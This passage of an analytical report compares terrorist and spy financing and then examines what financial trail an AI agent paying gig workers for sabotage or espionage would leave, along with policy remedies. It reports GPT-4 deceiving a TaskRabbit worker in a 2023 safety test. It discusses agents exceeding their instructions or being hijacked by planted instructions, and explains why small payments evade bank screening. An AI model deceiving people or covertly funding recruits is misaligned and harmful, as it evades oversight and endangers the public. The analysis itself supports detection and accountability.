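Investigators more often used financial evidence to confirm or widen a case after they had identified a suspect. It supported eleven extra charges against Hansen and may have led investigators from Pavan to other people paid by the same source. It also helped show that Schultz and Wei were selling information rather than just being careless with it, but it added very little to the case against Earl.

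## Why small payments escape notice: evidence from terrorist financing

Governments have published far more about how terrorists paid for attacks than about how handlers paid spies. The terrorism records are useful for comparison because most attacks are cheap, and banks and police have tried for more than two decades to spot the money in advance.

### Three attacks and their bank records

The attacks of 11 September 2001 were unusually expensive. The 9/11 Commission's *The Financing of the 9/11 Plot* puts the cost at $400,000 to $500,000, nearly all of it from al-Qaeda. About $300,000 went through American bank accounts that the hijackers had opened in their own names. Ali Abdul Aziz Ali, a helper in Dubai, sent $119,500 of this in six transfers during 2000.

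No bank filed a suspicious activity report on any of the 19 hijackers before the attacks, and the commission's staff thought that, even in hindsight, no bank should have. The closest thing to a warning came in June 2001, when a Florida bank refused to cash a $2,180 cheque and told its branches to watch the account for fraud. Ali's largest transfer, $70,000, worried the plot's leader, Khalid Sheikh Mohammed, but Ali worked for a computer wholesaler, and Dubai computer companies often sent such sums. *Facilitating Disaster*, a CIA paper from August 2002, concluded that the plotters had done little that would have alerted the authorities, even under the tighter security that followed the attacks.

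The same records became very useful after the attacks. Ali's first transfer, of $5,000, was one of his two smallest but among the most revealing. The exchange house had copied his work identity card and kept his phone number and work address, which helped the FBI identify him and work out his later aliases.

The bombs that killed 191 people on trains in Madrid in March 2004 cost much less, though accounts of the Spanish indictment disagree on the figure. *The March 11 Train Bombings in Madrid* (Clifford, 2006), an article for US National Security Agency staff, gives €54,271 (about $66,000), with another €105,000 and up to €1.5 million in drugs and cash held in reserve. The Southeast Missourian's *Judge indicts 29 people in Madrid train bombings* gives about $120,000, including safe houses. The two figures may cover different expenses. IEMed's *Le financement du terrorisme* (2018) still uses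 a figure of $10,000, which looks much too low.

Oftedal (2015), in *The financing of jihadi terrorist cells in Europe*, reports that the Madrid bombers raised most of their money by selling drugs and also swapped drugs for stolen explosives. No bank statement could have shown that exchange. Financial records still helped afterwards, since Spanish prosecutors had evidence of transactions as well as telephone transcripts.

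The London bombings of July 2005 cost less than £8,000, according to the House of Commons' *Report of the Official Account of the Bombings in London* (2006). Investigators found no sign of outside funding. Mohammad Sidique Khan, who apparently provided most of the money, had a steady work history, credit cards and a £10,000 personal loan, which exceeded the cost of the attack. He defaulted on the loan. Another bomber, Jermaine Lindsay, wrote cheques that bounced. His bank noticed, and its investigators visited his house the day after the bombings, but the problem looked like an ordinary bad debt.

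The largest sum in the London case was a false lead. Newspapers reported that a third bomber, Shehzad Tanweer, had left £121,000 of unknown origin in a bank account, at least 15 times the cost of the attack. Oftedal notes that police reportedly decided the money was not terrorist money and might have come from a relative's attempted tax fraud.

### Oftedal's study of 40 cells

Emilie Oftedal, a researcher at the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, examined whether such cheap attacks were typical. She selected the 49 best documented of 123 jihadist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013. Forty cells were behind these 49 plots, and she searched court documents and press reports for each cell's income, transfers and costs.

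| Estimated cost | Number of plots |
|---|---|
| Nothing spent before the plot was stopped | 3 |
| Less than $100 | 3 |
| $100 to $1,000 | 4 |
| $1,000 to $10,000 | 20 |
| $10,000 to $20,000 | 5 |
| More than $20,000 | 3 |
| Impossible to estimate | 2 |

Three-quarters of these plots cost less than $10,000. The share is 77% (27 of 35) if the three that cost nothing and the two without an estimate are left out. But for foiled plots, Oftedal counted only what the plotters had already spent, so some would have cost more if they had gone ahead.

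In 58% of the cells, members used their own pay, benefits or savings to cover at least part of the cost. About 47% of the cells were entirely self-financed, counting money from robbery and drug dealing as well as wages. Only two cells depended wholly on money from outsiders.

Self-financed cells carried out 53% of their plots, compared with 21% for cells with some outside support. One explanation is that a cell without an outside funder has no financial link to a known terrorist. But self-financed cells also tended to be smaller and to plan simpler attacks, which would make them harder to detect however they were funded.

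Reinares (2025), in *Lo que el 11-M nos sigue enseñando sobre la incesante amenaza*, qualifies this result, arguing that cells connected to a parent organisation tend to be more effective and more lethal. Cells with outside support may complete fewer plots but kill more people when they succeed. Oftedal's count would not show this difference because it treats an axe attack and a train bombing alike.

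Other studies add to Oftedal's account of where the money comes from. The Swedish Defence University's *How the financing of terrorist activities can be prevented* (2017) describes people using Swedish state benefits to pay for trips to terrorist training camps. Basra and Neumann, in *Criminal Pasts, Terrorist Futures*, cite German police figures showing that two-thirds of 669 people who went to fight abroad already had police records. Crime is therefore a plausible source of funds, although a police record does not show how someone paid for a plot. Oftedal found no cell that used virtual currency and only two that used money from Islamic charities. Both findings may be out of date, because ICCT (2022) reports that terrorists have since found new ways to raise and move money and gone back to abusing charities.

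### Neumann and his critics

Peter Neumann, a professor of security studies at King's College London, argued in *Don't Follow the Money* (2017) that banks cannot pick out terrorists unless someone gives them names. He also argued that terrorists have many ways to raise and move money outside the banking system, and that pressure on banks drives them towards channels that are harder to watch, while the controls burden businesses and hold up humanitarian aid. He saw "no evidence" that efforts to stop terrorist financing had ever defeated a terrorist campaign, and wanted governments to shift their attention away from the financial sector.

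American banks' experience supports his first point. The 9/11 Commission's *Combating Terrorist Financing in the United States* describes how a consortium of the largest banks spent two years working with government investigators to develop a financial profile of terrorist operatives, and concluded that they could not. The FBI had found some features the hijackers shared, such as wire transfers from the United Arab Emirates and heavy spending on flight schools. These might have caught someone repeating the same plot but would not have caught the London bombers. Even a better profile would have faced the base rate problem that affects screening for spies.

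In *Can Bankers Fight Terrorism?*, Levitt and Bauer (2017) called Neumann's recommendation "bad advice". They replied that nobody expects financial tools to defeat terrorism alone. They argued that financial intelligence helps investigators map networks and prosecute members, and that financial pressure limits what organisations can do, even if it does not stop a particular attack. According to the American Security Project, Danielle Camner Lindholm, who co-wrote another reply, objected that Neumann had given an incomplete picture of how governments use these tools.

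There is good evidence that financial records help investigators map networks, as the reconstruction of Ali's transfers shows. Prosecutions over modest sums have also succeeded. A court convicted Nasserdine Menni, who lived in Glasgow, of sending £5,725 to the bank account of the man who carried out a suicide bombing in Stockholm in 2010.

It is less clear how far financial controls constrain terrorists. Nearly a third of the cells Oftedal studied showed signs of being short of money, and outside funding became rarer after 2001, when governments tightened the rules. But terrorist networks were also becoming less centralised, and a cell without outside money may choose a cheaper attack. A 2004 United Nations report found that sanctions and similar measures had had only a limited effect on al-Qaeda, according to CBS News.

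Neumann and his critics are partly answering different questions. Roth, Greenburg and Wille had already concluded in the 9/11 Commission staff report, *Monograph on Terrorist Financing*, that cutting off al-Qaeda's money was essentially impossible but that tracking it was a very effective way to find operatives and disrupt plots. They also say that the FBI's rapid access to financial records had prevented attacks abroad on several occasions. They give too little detail for outsiders to check this, and stopping a few attacks would not show that financial tracking can defeat a campaign.

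Neumann is probably right that banks can rarely recognise an unknown terrorist, but his recommendation goes too far, because investigators who already have a suspect's name still need the banks' records.

### Comparing $1,000 with $50,000

Small payments are hard to spot partly because ordinary income varies from month to month. For example, a hypothetical bank might have a million similar customers who each receive an average of $4,000 a month. Overtime, refunds and repayments from friends make each customer's monthly total vary, with a standard deviation of $600. If the variation follows a bell curve, about two months in three fall within $600 of the average.

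A handler pays one bank customer $1,000 and another $50,000. The bank flags any account whose monthly receipts exceed the average by more than a set amount.

| Amount above average that triggers a flag | Innocent accounts flagged each month | Chance of flagging the $1,000 recruit | Chance of flagging the $50,000 recruit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | About 48,000 | 50% | Almost 100% |
| $1,850 | About 1,000 | 8% | Almost 100% |
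| $10,000 | Almost none | Almost 0% | Almost 100% |

With the lowest trigger, the bank would miss the first recruit half the time, because the payment might arrive in a month when other income was low. It would also flag about 44% of innocent customers at least once a year. Raising the trigger would soon eliminate the false alarms, but the bank would also miss the recruit. The $50,000 payment is more than 80 times the standard deviation, so the bank can set a high trigger and still detect it.

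Real accounts are less regular because people sell cars and inherit money. Even the highest trigger would therefore flag some innocent customers, and a $50,000 receipt would still need an explanation.

Repeated payments are easier to see than a single one. If the handler paid $1,000 every month for a year, the recruit would receive an extra $12,000. Assuming that each month's income varied independently, good and bad months would partly cancel out, and the standard deviation of a year's income would be only about $2,100. But an honest second job would produce the same increase, so the investigator would still have to ask who was paying.

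### Signals that do not depend on the amount

Investigators can use a shared payer to find other suspects, whether each person received $50 or $5,000. Suppose police arrest an arsonist and identify the account that paid him. If that account also paid six other people, investigators have six names to check instead of 48,000. This works only if the account belongs to the handler and not to a payment company with thousands of unrelated customers.

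Timing is a weaker signal. Someone who receives ten transfers a month, on random days, has about a 28% chance of receiving at least one on any given day, so a transfer on the day of a fire is weak evidence. The chance of receiving transfers on the days of three separate fires by coincidence is about 2%, so a match on all three would be useful evidence against one of five suspects. Among a million such customers, however, about 23,000 would match by chance.

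The 11 September case shows how much investigators can learn from an address or a shared account. By August 2001 the US government had reason to believe that two of the hijackers, Nawaf al-Hazmi and Khalid al-Mihdhar, were al-Qaeda operatives. Both had accounts at small New Jersey banks and used them until the day before the attacks. Hazmi and two other hijackers had opened accounts at the same time, giving the same address. On 27 August he used his debit card to buy plane tickets for himself and his brother, who was also in the plot. The 9/11 Commission staff concluded that, with prompt access to these records, the FBI might have connected all five men who hijacked American Airlines Flight 77.

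These connections did not depend on a large payment, but they did require a name to start from. The FBI also had no practical way to ask thousands of banks about Hazmi and Mihdhar in time. Section 314(a) of the PATRIOT Act later created a way to do this. In one terrorism case, investigators found two accounts by conventional means, then used a 314(a) request to find 19 more.

### What carries over to paid recruits

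The London bombers had no paymaster, so the 11 September plot and the Stockholm bombing, in which someone sent money to the attackers, are better comparisons for a paid recruit. In both cases the transfers looked ordinary at first but later helped investigators identify the sender.

Payments do not always leave a bank record. In Oftedal's study, most cells with outside support received it in cash, usually at a meeting.

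Proof of payment may also fail to show whether the payer knew what the money was for. Before the attempted car bombings in London and Glasgow in 2007, a junior doctor gave one of the attackers £1,300 in cash. He said he had lent the money without knowing its purpose, and the court acquitted him. A courier or other intermediary who pays a saboteur could offer the same defence, and bank records alone could not disprove it.

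Terrorists usually spend the money they receive on the attack, and the 11 September hijackers sent about $26,000 back to al-Qaeda's helper in Dubai. A spy, by contrast, can keep the pay and may receive it for years, which gives investigators time to notice unexplained affluence. Someone paid a few hundred dollars for a single act of sabotage is closer to the terrorist cases. Calculating that person's net worth would probably be a waste of time, and investigators would do better to look for the payer.

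Identifying who made a payment may not reveal who funded it. American investigators traced most of the money for the 11 September attacks to Khalid Sheikh Mohammed but could not establish where he got it.

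## What trail an AI paying human recruits would leave

An AI agent is a program that uses an AI model to carry out tasks, such as booking travel or writing software, with little supervision. Some agents can now spend money and hire people. No public case shows an agent paying someone to spy or commit sabotage on its own initiative, so any account of the trail it would leave is partly conjecture. But there is good evidence on how agents pay for things and what records those payments create.

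### How agents pay

Most AI agents spend someone else's money. An agent needs a user's card details or login before it can hire anyone through a freelance platform, according to *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026), a legal analysis of AI agents that hire people. The bank that issued the card knows its customer's name, so an investigator who finds such a payment has a person to question.

Technology companies have also built payment systems for AI agents. *Who's Actually Paying?* (Hodge, 2026), a post from the blockchain tracing firm TRM Labs, describes four of them.

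| System | Main developers | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| AP2 | Google | Verify that a user authorised an agent's purchases |
| ACP | OpenAI and Stripe, a payments company | Let users buy from a merchant during a conversation with an AI assistant |
| MPP | Stripe and Tempo | Let programs pay each other for data and computing |
| x402 | Coinbase and Cloudflare | Make a cryptocurrency payment part of a web request |

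The most widely used payment protocol for AI agents is x402, and it is the only one whose payments are all visible on public ledgers. A program asks a website for something, such as data, and the site replies with a price. The program can then pay without a person's approval by sending back a signed authorisation. A company called a facilitator puts the payment on the ledger and covers the transaction fee.

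Hodge counted 198.9 million x402 payments worth about $52.7 million between May 2025 and September 2026, an average of roughly 26 cents. Hodge then excluded payments from a wallet to itself, bulk payments from one or two payers, and payments to sellers with fewer than ten buyers. Of the remaining $25.6 million, only 0.6% to 7.5% (about $150,000 to $1.9 million) looked like payments by agents. The true figure could be higher, because the tests exclude agents that repeatedly pay one service the same price.

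*How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), an academic study, also found much less real activity than the totals suggest. About 85% of the 136.7 million x402 payments it examined on a ledger called Base either moved money in a circle or kept it within a group of linked wallets. Visa, which paid for its own study, put x402's total at $15 million by April 2026 after excluding test payments and similar activity. The newer MPP handled about $25,000 in its first few weeks.

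Most of this money went to online services or cryptocurrency speculation, not to people running errands, so the figures show how an agent might cover its running costs but little about how it would pay recruits.

Some AI agents have their own cryptocurrency wallets. According to Ling and colleagues, the companies that provide these wallets commonly hold their customers' funds and top up many wallets from one central account. Such a company should know which customer an agent works for, but the ledger does not show this.

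### Services for hiring people

In a 2023 safety test, OpenAI's GPT-4 claimed to have a vision impairment to get a worker on the errand site TaskRabbit to solve a puzzle designed to keep bots out. AI agents can now use sites built for them.

The best known is RentAHuman, which Alexander Liteplo and Patricia Tani launched in early February 2026. People and AI agents can post tasks there, and workers apply to do them. The site holds the buyer's money in escrow until the buyer approves proof of the work, such as a photograph. It can pay workers through a cryptocurrency wallet, Stripe or platform credit, according to heise online's *Rent a human*.

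In December 2026, RentAHuman's home page, *Hire humans for any task*, advertised more than 787,000 worker profiles. Far fewer people probably earn anything. In Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026), a reporter describes working on the site for two days and earning nothing.

Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, collected all 303 tasks publicly visible on the site on 20 February. The median price was $25 per worker. Software had posted 99 of the tasks through the site's connections for programs and AI models, but the researchers could not tell how many came from an agent acting alone. Workers had filled very few of the 12,049 places offered, either 0.8% or 2.4% depending on which of the paper's figures is used.

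The researchers found six kinds of abuse, including account fraud, impersonation and the collection of information about places and people. The paper is also inconsistent about how many tasks were abusive. The cases listed under the six headings add up to 35, or about 12% of the tasks, but the paper gives 51, or about 17%, in its test of screening rules. One task was to find a named person in San Francisco and make contact face to face. The study doesn't connect any of the tasks to a foreign intelligence service.

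One of its examples shows how hard it is to tell who is behind a task. An account called "Clawdia" posted a request for someone to take a cold drink to a man at a particular door in Barcelona at exactly 19:30. Mehta and Deshkumar classed the request as relevant to security and saw no sign that a person had reviewed it. Krook quotes what appears to be the same posting, in which the agent says that "my human David" wants a Pepsi. The request may have been a stunt, a real errand or a test, and the posting would look much the same in each case.

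RentAHuman's home page invites buyers to check whether a worker's profile has been verified, but it mentions no checks on buyers. The site may still check them, as may the firms that process its payments. Stripe's terms for the United Arab Emirates allow it to ask businesses for identity documents and information about their owners. Gigclaw, a small rival to RentAHuman, requires workers to provide government identification and tax numbers before it pays them (*Legal & Policies*, 2026). Workers' identities may therefore be better documented than buyers', which would help investigators find the person who carried out an act of sabotage more than the person who paid for it.

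The clearest documented case of an AI hiring people involved no secrecy. Andon Labs, which tests agents in real businesses, told an agent called Luna to open a shop in San Francisco. The company signed the lease and supplied $100,000 and a corporate card, according to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human*. Luna hired two full-time workers, but Fortune (2026) reports that Andon Labs formally employs them. An investigator would find a lease, card statements and wage records in the company's name, as with any small employer.

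### The five stages with an AI as the payer

A harmful agent might not have a company like Andon Labs behind it. The table compares a state handler with an agent at each of the five stages of a payment. The right-hand column is partly conjecture.

| Stage | State handler | AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Obtaining the money | State budget or front company, with the main records abroad | Money from its owner, or possibly from online work or theft |
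| Delivering it | Cash, courier, dead drop or electronic transfer | Electronic transfer, or cash through a human helper |
| Receiving it | Cash may leave no record until the recruit deposits it | A platform, bank or public ledger normally has a record at once |
| Storing it | At home, in a foreign account or with the sponsor | Usually in the recruit's ordinary account or wallet |
| Spending it | A large payment may cause visible affluence | The same for a large payment, but a small one changes little |

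An AI agent would differ most from a state in how it delivers cash. A state can send banknotes abroad in a diplomatic pouch, which customs officers may not open, and have an embassy officer hand them over. An AI agent would need a person to collect and deliver the cash, as in the Livermore locker payment, and that person could be seen, questioned or persuaded to testify.

A state can also get money more easily than an AI agent can. If the agent used its owner's account, the owner's statement would show payments they might not recognise. If it earned money online, its clients would have contracts and messages. If it stole the money, the victim would have a reason to call the police. But a foreign intelligence service could fund the agent, and the source of the money would then be as hard to find as it is now.

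An AI agent may leave other records besides financial ones. The company that runs the model may keep the instructions it received and the text it produced. A cloud provider knows who rented the computer, and a hiring platform has the postings, messages and logins. These logs could show what a payment was for, which bank statements rarely do. But companies delete logs, and if someone runs a model on their own computer, there may be no outside company to ask. A model's written reasoning is also an imperfect guide to why it acted.

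### Why the trail might be easier to follow

An AI agent's payments are digital from the start, so some organisation or ledger has probably recorded each one. On x402, 99.6% of the money moved in the stablecoin USDC, which its issuer can freeze.

If an agent hired many people from one account, one worker's mistake could also expose the others. The 99 tasks that software posted on RentAHuman came from only 28 accounts, and the five busiest posted 49 of them. One account posted 20 tasks under three names, including "Claude", but the site had given it a single identifier that linked them all. If police had questioned a worker on one of those tasks, they could have used the site's records to find the other 19.

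The platform's records also connect each payment to a task. A posting on RentAHuman lists the job, the price and the proof required, whereas prosecutors had to rely on John Walker's word for much of what Jerry Whitworth was paid to do.

Recruits who don't know whom they are working for should make better witnesses than spies. These recruits have no reason to hide the money or destroy messages, and some may report the income on their tax returns. Many would probably want to help investigators after learning what their work was for.

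### Why it might be harder to follow

A bank has little reason to question a $25 payment, and the money doesn't make the recipient visibly richer. Hodge points out that AI agents' payments fall below nearly every limit on value but exceed nearly every limit on the number of payments. Controls designed for people therefore tend either to miss these payments or to flag many harmless ones.

The tasks may look ordinary. In seven of the RentAHuman tasks, an automated system asked workers to phone an organisation and send back structured answers, in at least one case about a public institution's opening hours. Mehta and Deshkumar counted these as abuse because the same method could gather information about a target. But a company that updates online maps might make identical requests, and a worker couldn't tell the difference.

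Workers also get little information about who is hiring them. The site's data described the buyer as "human" in 300 of the 303 tasks, including all 99 that software had posted.

Some recruits may leave no payment record because nobody pays them. One of the researchers applied for a task to follow an Instagram page, did it, sent proof and received nothing. Of the 37 tasks marked as completed, 35 showed no worker as hired. Some of those buyers may have just closed their postings, but others could have got work for free. An investigator who looked only at payments would miss anyone who worked unpaid.

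The payer may be the hardest person to identify. If police find that an agent's account paid a saboteur, there are at least three explanations, which match the three kinds of adversary in Mehta and Deshkumar's paper. A person may have told the agent to make the payment, the agent may have gone beyond its instructions, or an outsider may have hijacked it by planting instructions in something it read. The payment record could be the same whether the owner was a culprit, as in the first case, or a victim, as in the third.

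Shared funding also doesn't prove that a single handler is behind several AI agents. A wallet that funded twenty agents, each paying recruits, might belong to one handler or to a legitimate wallet provider, and the investigator would need the provider's files to tell which.

Both sets of arguments rely on things that nobody has measured well.

| Open question | Evidence that would help answer it |
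|---|---|
| Can investigators get from one recruit to the rest? | A trial with harmless tasks, in which investigators start with one worker's name |
| Do platforms know who their buyers are? | An independent audit of how many buyer accounts lead to a real person |
| Do workers recognise and report suspicious tasks? | Complaint records, or a supervised experiment with planted tasks |
| Do payment firms notice patterns of small payments? | A count of sabotage cases in which a firm raised the alarm before an arrest |
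| Would the model's logs still exist? | Companies' retention periods, and how often they can answer police requests |
| Did a person or the agent decide to pay? | Logs from real incidents, compared with the owner's instructions |

### One insider or fifty gig workers

The balance depends heavily on what the payer is buying. Suppose a foreign service gives a cleared employee $50,000 in cash for secret documents, and an AI agent pays fifty gig workers $100 each through a platform to photograph buildings, deliver parcels and make phone calls. Together, the gig workers' tasks help someone sabotage a power station. The second operation costs $5,000, a tenth as much as the first.

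These are the main records in the insider's case.

| Record | Holder | Possible alarm before harm | Use afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report of a large cash deposit | FinCEN | Only if the insider deposits more than $10,000 in a day | Shows when cash arrived |
| Bank and card statements | Banks and card companies | Unusual deposits or spending, if someone checks | Allow a calculation of unexplained income |
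| Customs declaration | Border authorities | A large sum after a foreign trip | Connects cash to travel |
| Searches of secret files | The employer | Searches unrelated to the insider's job | Show what the insider may have sold |
| Payment accounts | The foreign service | None | Could prove the payment if a defector supplied them |

The gig workers' case produces more records, in more places.

| Record | Holder | Possible alarm before harm | Use afterwards |
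|---|---|---|---|
| Postings, messages and proof of work | The platform | A suspicious request, or several that make sense only together | Shows what each worker did and when |
| Buyer's identity, logins and funding | The platform and its payment firm | A false identity or stolen card | Leads towards the payer |
| Workers' identities and payments | The platform, payment firm and banks | Almost none | Identifies up to fifty witnesses |
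| Cryptocurrency transfers, if any | Public ledger | A payment from an address already under suspicion | Connects workers who shared a payer |
| Instructions and model output | The AI company | A harmful plan, if the company monitors for one | May show who intended what |
| Server rental | Cloud provider | Little | May identify whoever ran the agent |

Banks would be almost useless for spotting the gig workers in advance. In the earlier example of a bank that flags unusual monthly income, an extra $100 would raise a customer's chance of exceeding the lowest trigger only from 4.8% to 6.7%. The $50,000 would stand out clearly if the insider deposited it all at once, but not if they kept it at home as cash.

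Financial warnings may also come too late in both cases, because a spy usually gets paid after handing over documents and the platform pays workers after they send proof. But the platform has one earlier record, because the buyer puts money into escrow before the work is done.

Any of fifty recruits could also report the payer. If each independently had a 2% chance of finding the task odd and telling someone, the chance of at least one report would be about 64%. At 0.5% each, it would be 22%. The 2% and 0.5% rates are invented, and one worker's complaint about photographing a building might be overlooked among hundreds about unpaid jobs. Some workers are wary, though. Moneywise reports that one of the two people Luna hired was worried at first about AI job scams.

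After the sabotage, police could use one worker's name to find the buyer's account, and through it the other 49 workers. Finding the insider may take years, but investigators can then usually guess which state was paying. They might identify every gig worker within weeks and still not know who was behind the account.

Compared with a state handler, an AI that paid recruits would probably leave a trail more useful for reconstructing what happened but less useful for preventing it. This applies mainly to small tasks. Fifty strangers cannot photograph documents in a locked office, so an AI trying to obtain secrets would still need an insider. A $50,000 electronic payment to that person would be easier to find than a state handler's cash.

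### Identifying agents and the people responsible for them

One way to make AI agents more accountable is to give each one an identity that can be traced to a person or company. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied ERC-8004, a voluntary system that lets anyone register an agent on a public ledger. It attracted more than 170,000 registrations between late January and mid-May 2026. Only 3% to 15% of them, depending on the ledger, had a valid registration file with at least one live service.

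ERC-8004 also lets users rate agents, but the median cost of faking or ruining a reputation was 5.5 cents on one ledger and less than half a cent on the other two. Owners can transfer registrations, so the person who registered an agent may no longer control it. The system may help agents find each other, but an investigator could not rely on it to find a suspect.

Google's AP2 is more promising because it checks that a user authorised the purchase. Google announced it in September 2025 with more than 60 partners, including Mastercard and PayPal, according to Splunk's *The Agent Economy*. If the user has also passed a bank's identity checks, the authorisation could lead investigators to a named person. AP2 would help less if the payer had stolen an identity, as North Korea's remote workers did, or used a system that required no authorisation.

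The law does not yet settle whose identity should count. *Security of Autonomous LLM Agents in Agentic Commerce* (2026), a review of the field, notes that know-your-customer rules assume a human account holder and raises the question of who the customer is when an agent controls the wallet. The simplest answer is to hold the person or company that set up the agent responsible for it. This would be a small burden for a business like Andon Labs but a greater one for hobbyists and small developers. People with good reasons for privacy would also have to identify themselves.

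### Checking the people who buy tasks

Hiring platforms are better placed than banks to notice a harmful series of tasks, because they can see what a buyer asks for. Mehta and Deshkumar tested seven simple screening rules, such as flagging requests to create accounts or to communicate outside the site. The rules flagged 52 of the 303 tasks, and the researchers judged 51 of those 52 to be abusive. At that rate, a reviewer would have had fewer than four postings a day to check.

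The rules would probably do worse in practice. The researchers wrote them after studying the same 303 tasks and didn't count obvious spam as false alarms. Many of the abusive tasks were also crude. A request to photograph a public building, however, uses no suspicious words, so a platform would have to compare tasks by the same buyer and consider what they could accomplish together. Nearly all the abuse it found would be ordinary fraud, which is worth stopping but would seldom lead to a spy.

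Verifying buyers would address the biggest gap in the gig workers' case. It would cost the platform money and put off some buyers, particularly those who want a $10 errand done quickly. Buyers might move to a competitor with weaker checks, so verification would work best if every platform had to do it. Platforms would also have to repeat the check, because people sell and lend verified accounts.

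Mehta and Deshkumar also want platforms to tell workers whether software posted a task, and to require human approval for risky tasks. These labels would be inexpensive and might prompt more workers to ask questions. They also propose stopping buyers from cancelling payment after a worker applies, which would protect workers and, as a side effect, leave investigators more payment records.

### Reporting, record-keeping and liability

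Governments could require platforms and payment firms to report suspicious activity by agents. Some already have such duties, but a marketplace that leaves payments to another company may not. The review of agent security adds that an agent moving money for other people could itself count as an unregistered money transmitter, and it is unclear whether whoever deployed it would then have the reporting duties.

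Hodge recommends monitoring the number of payments as well as their value. That makes sense for finding one account that pays many people, but requiring firms to file reports based on that number could produce many useless reports. If 0.1% of the x402 payments Hodge counted had triggered a report, firms would have filed about 150,000 a year, on payments averaging 26 cents. That would add about 3% to the number of suspicious activity reports FinCEN already receives.

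Keeping records would be more useful than reporting every odd payment. Platforms could preserve a buyer's postings, logins and funding details for a fixed period, and investigators could ask for them once they had a suspect. The same review argues that firms should log an agent's reasoning as well as its transactions. These logs could help show whether a person ordered a payment, but they may contain medical, legal or commercial secrets, and a large store of them would attract thieves. Governments would need to limit who could read the logs and how long companies kept them.

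Liability rules could give owners a reason to supervise their agents. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) notes that an agent has no legal identity, so its contract with a worker must belong to the developer, the account's owner or the platform. Krook proposes that users and workers be strictly liable, meaning liable without proof of intent, for risks that are common knowledge. Developers would be strictly liable for public harm and systemic risks.

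The case for making users liable is fairly strong, because they control what the agent can spend. Extending strict liability to workers could backfire. A courier who realises that last week's parcel was part of an attack may be the first person able to identify the buyer's account, but would be less likely to call the police if doing so could get them convicted.
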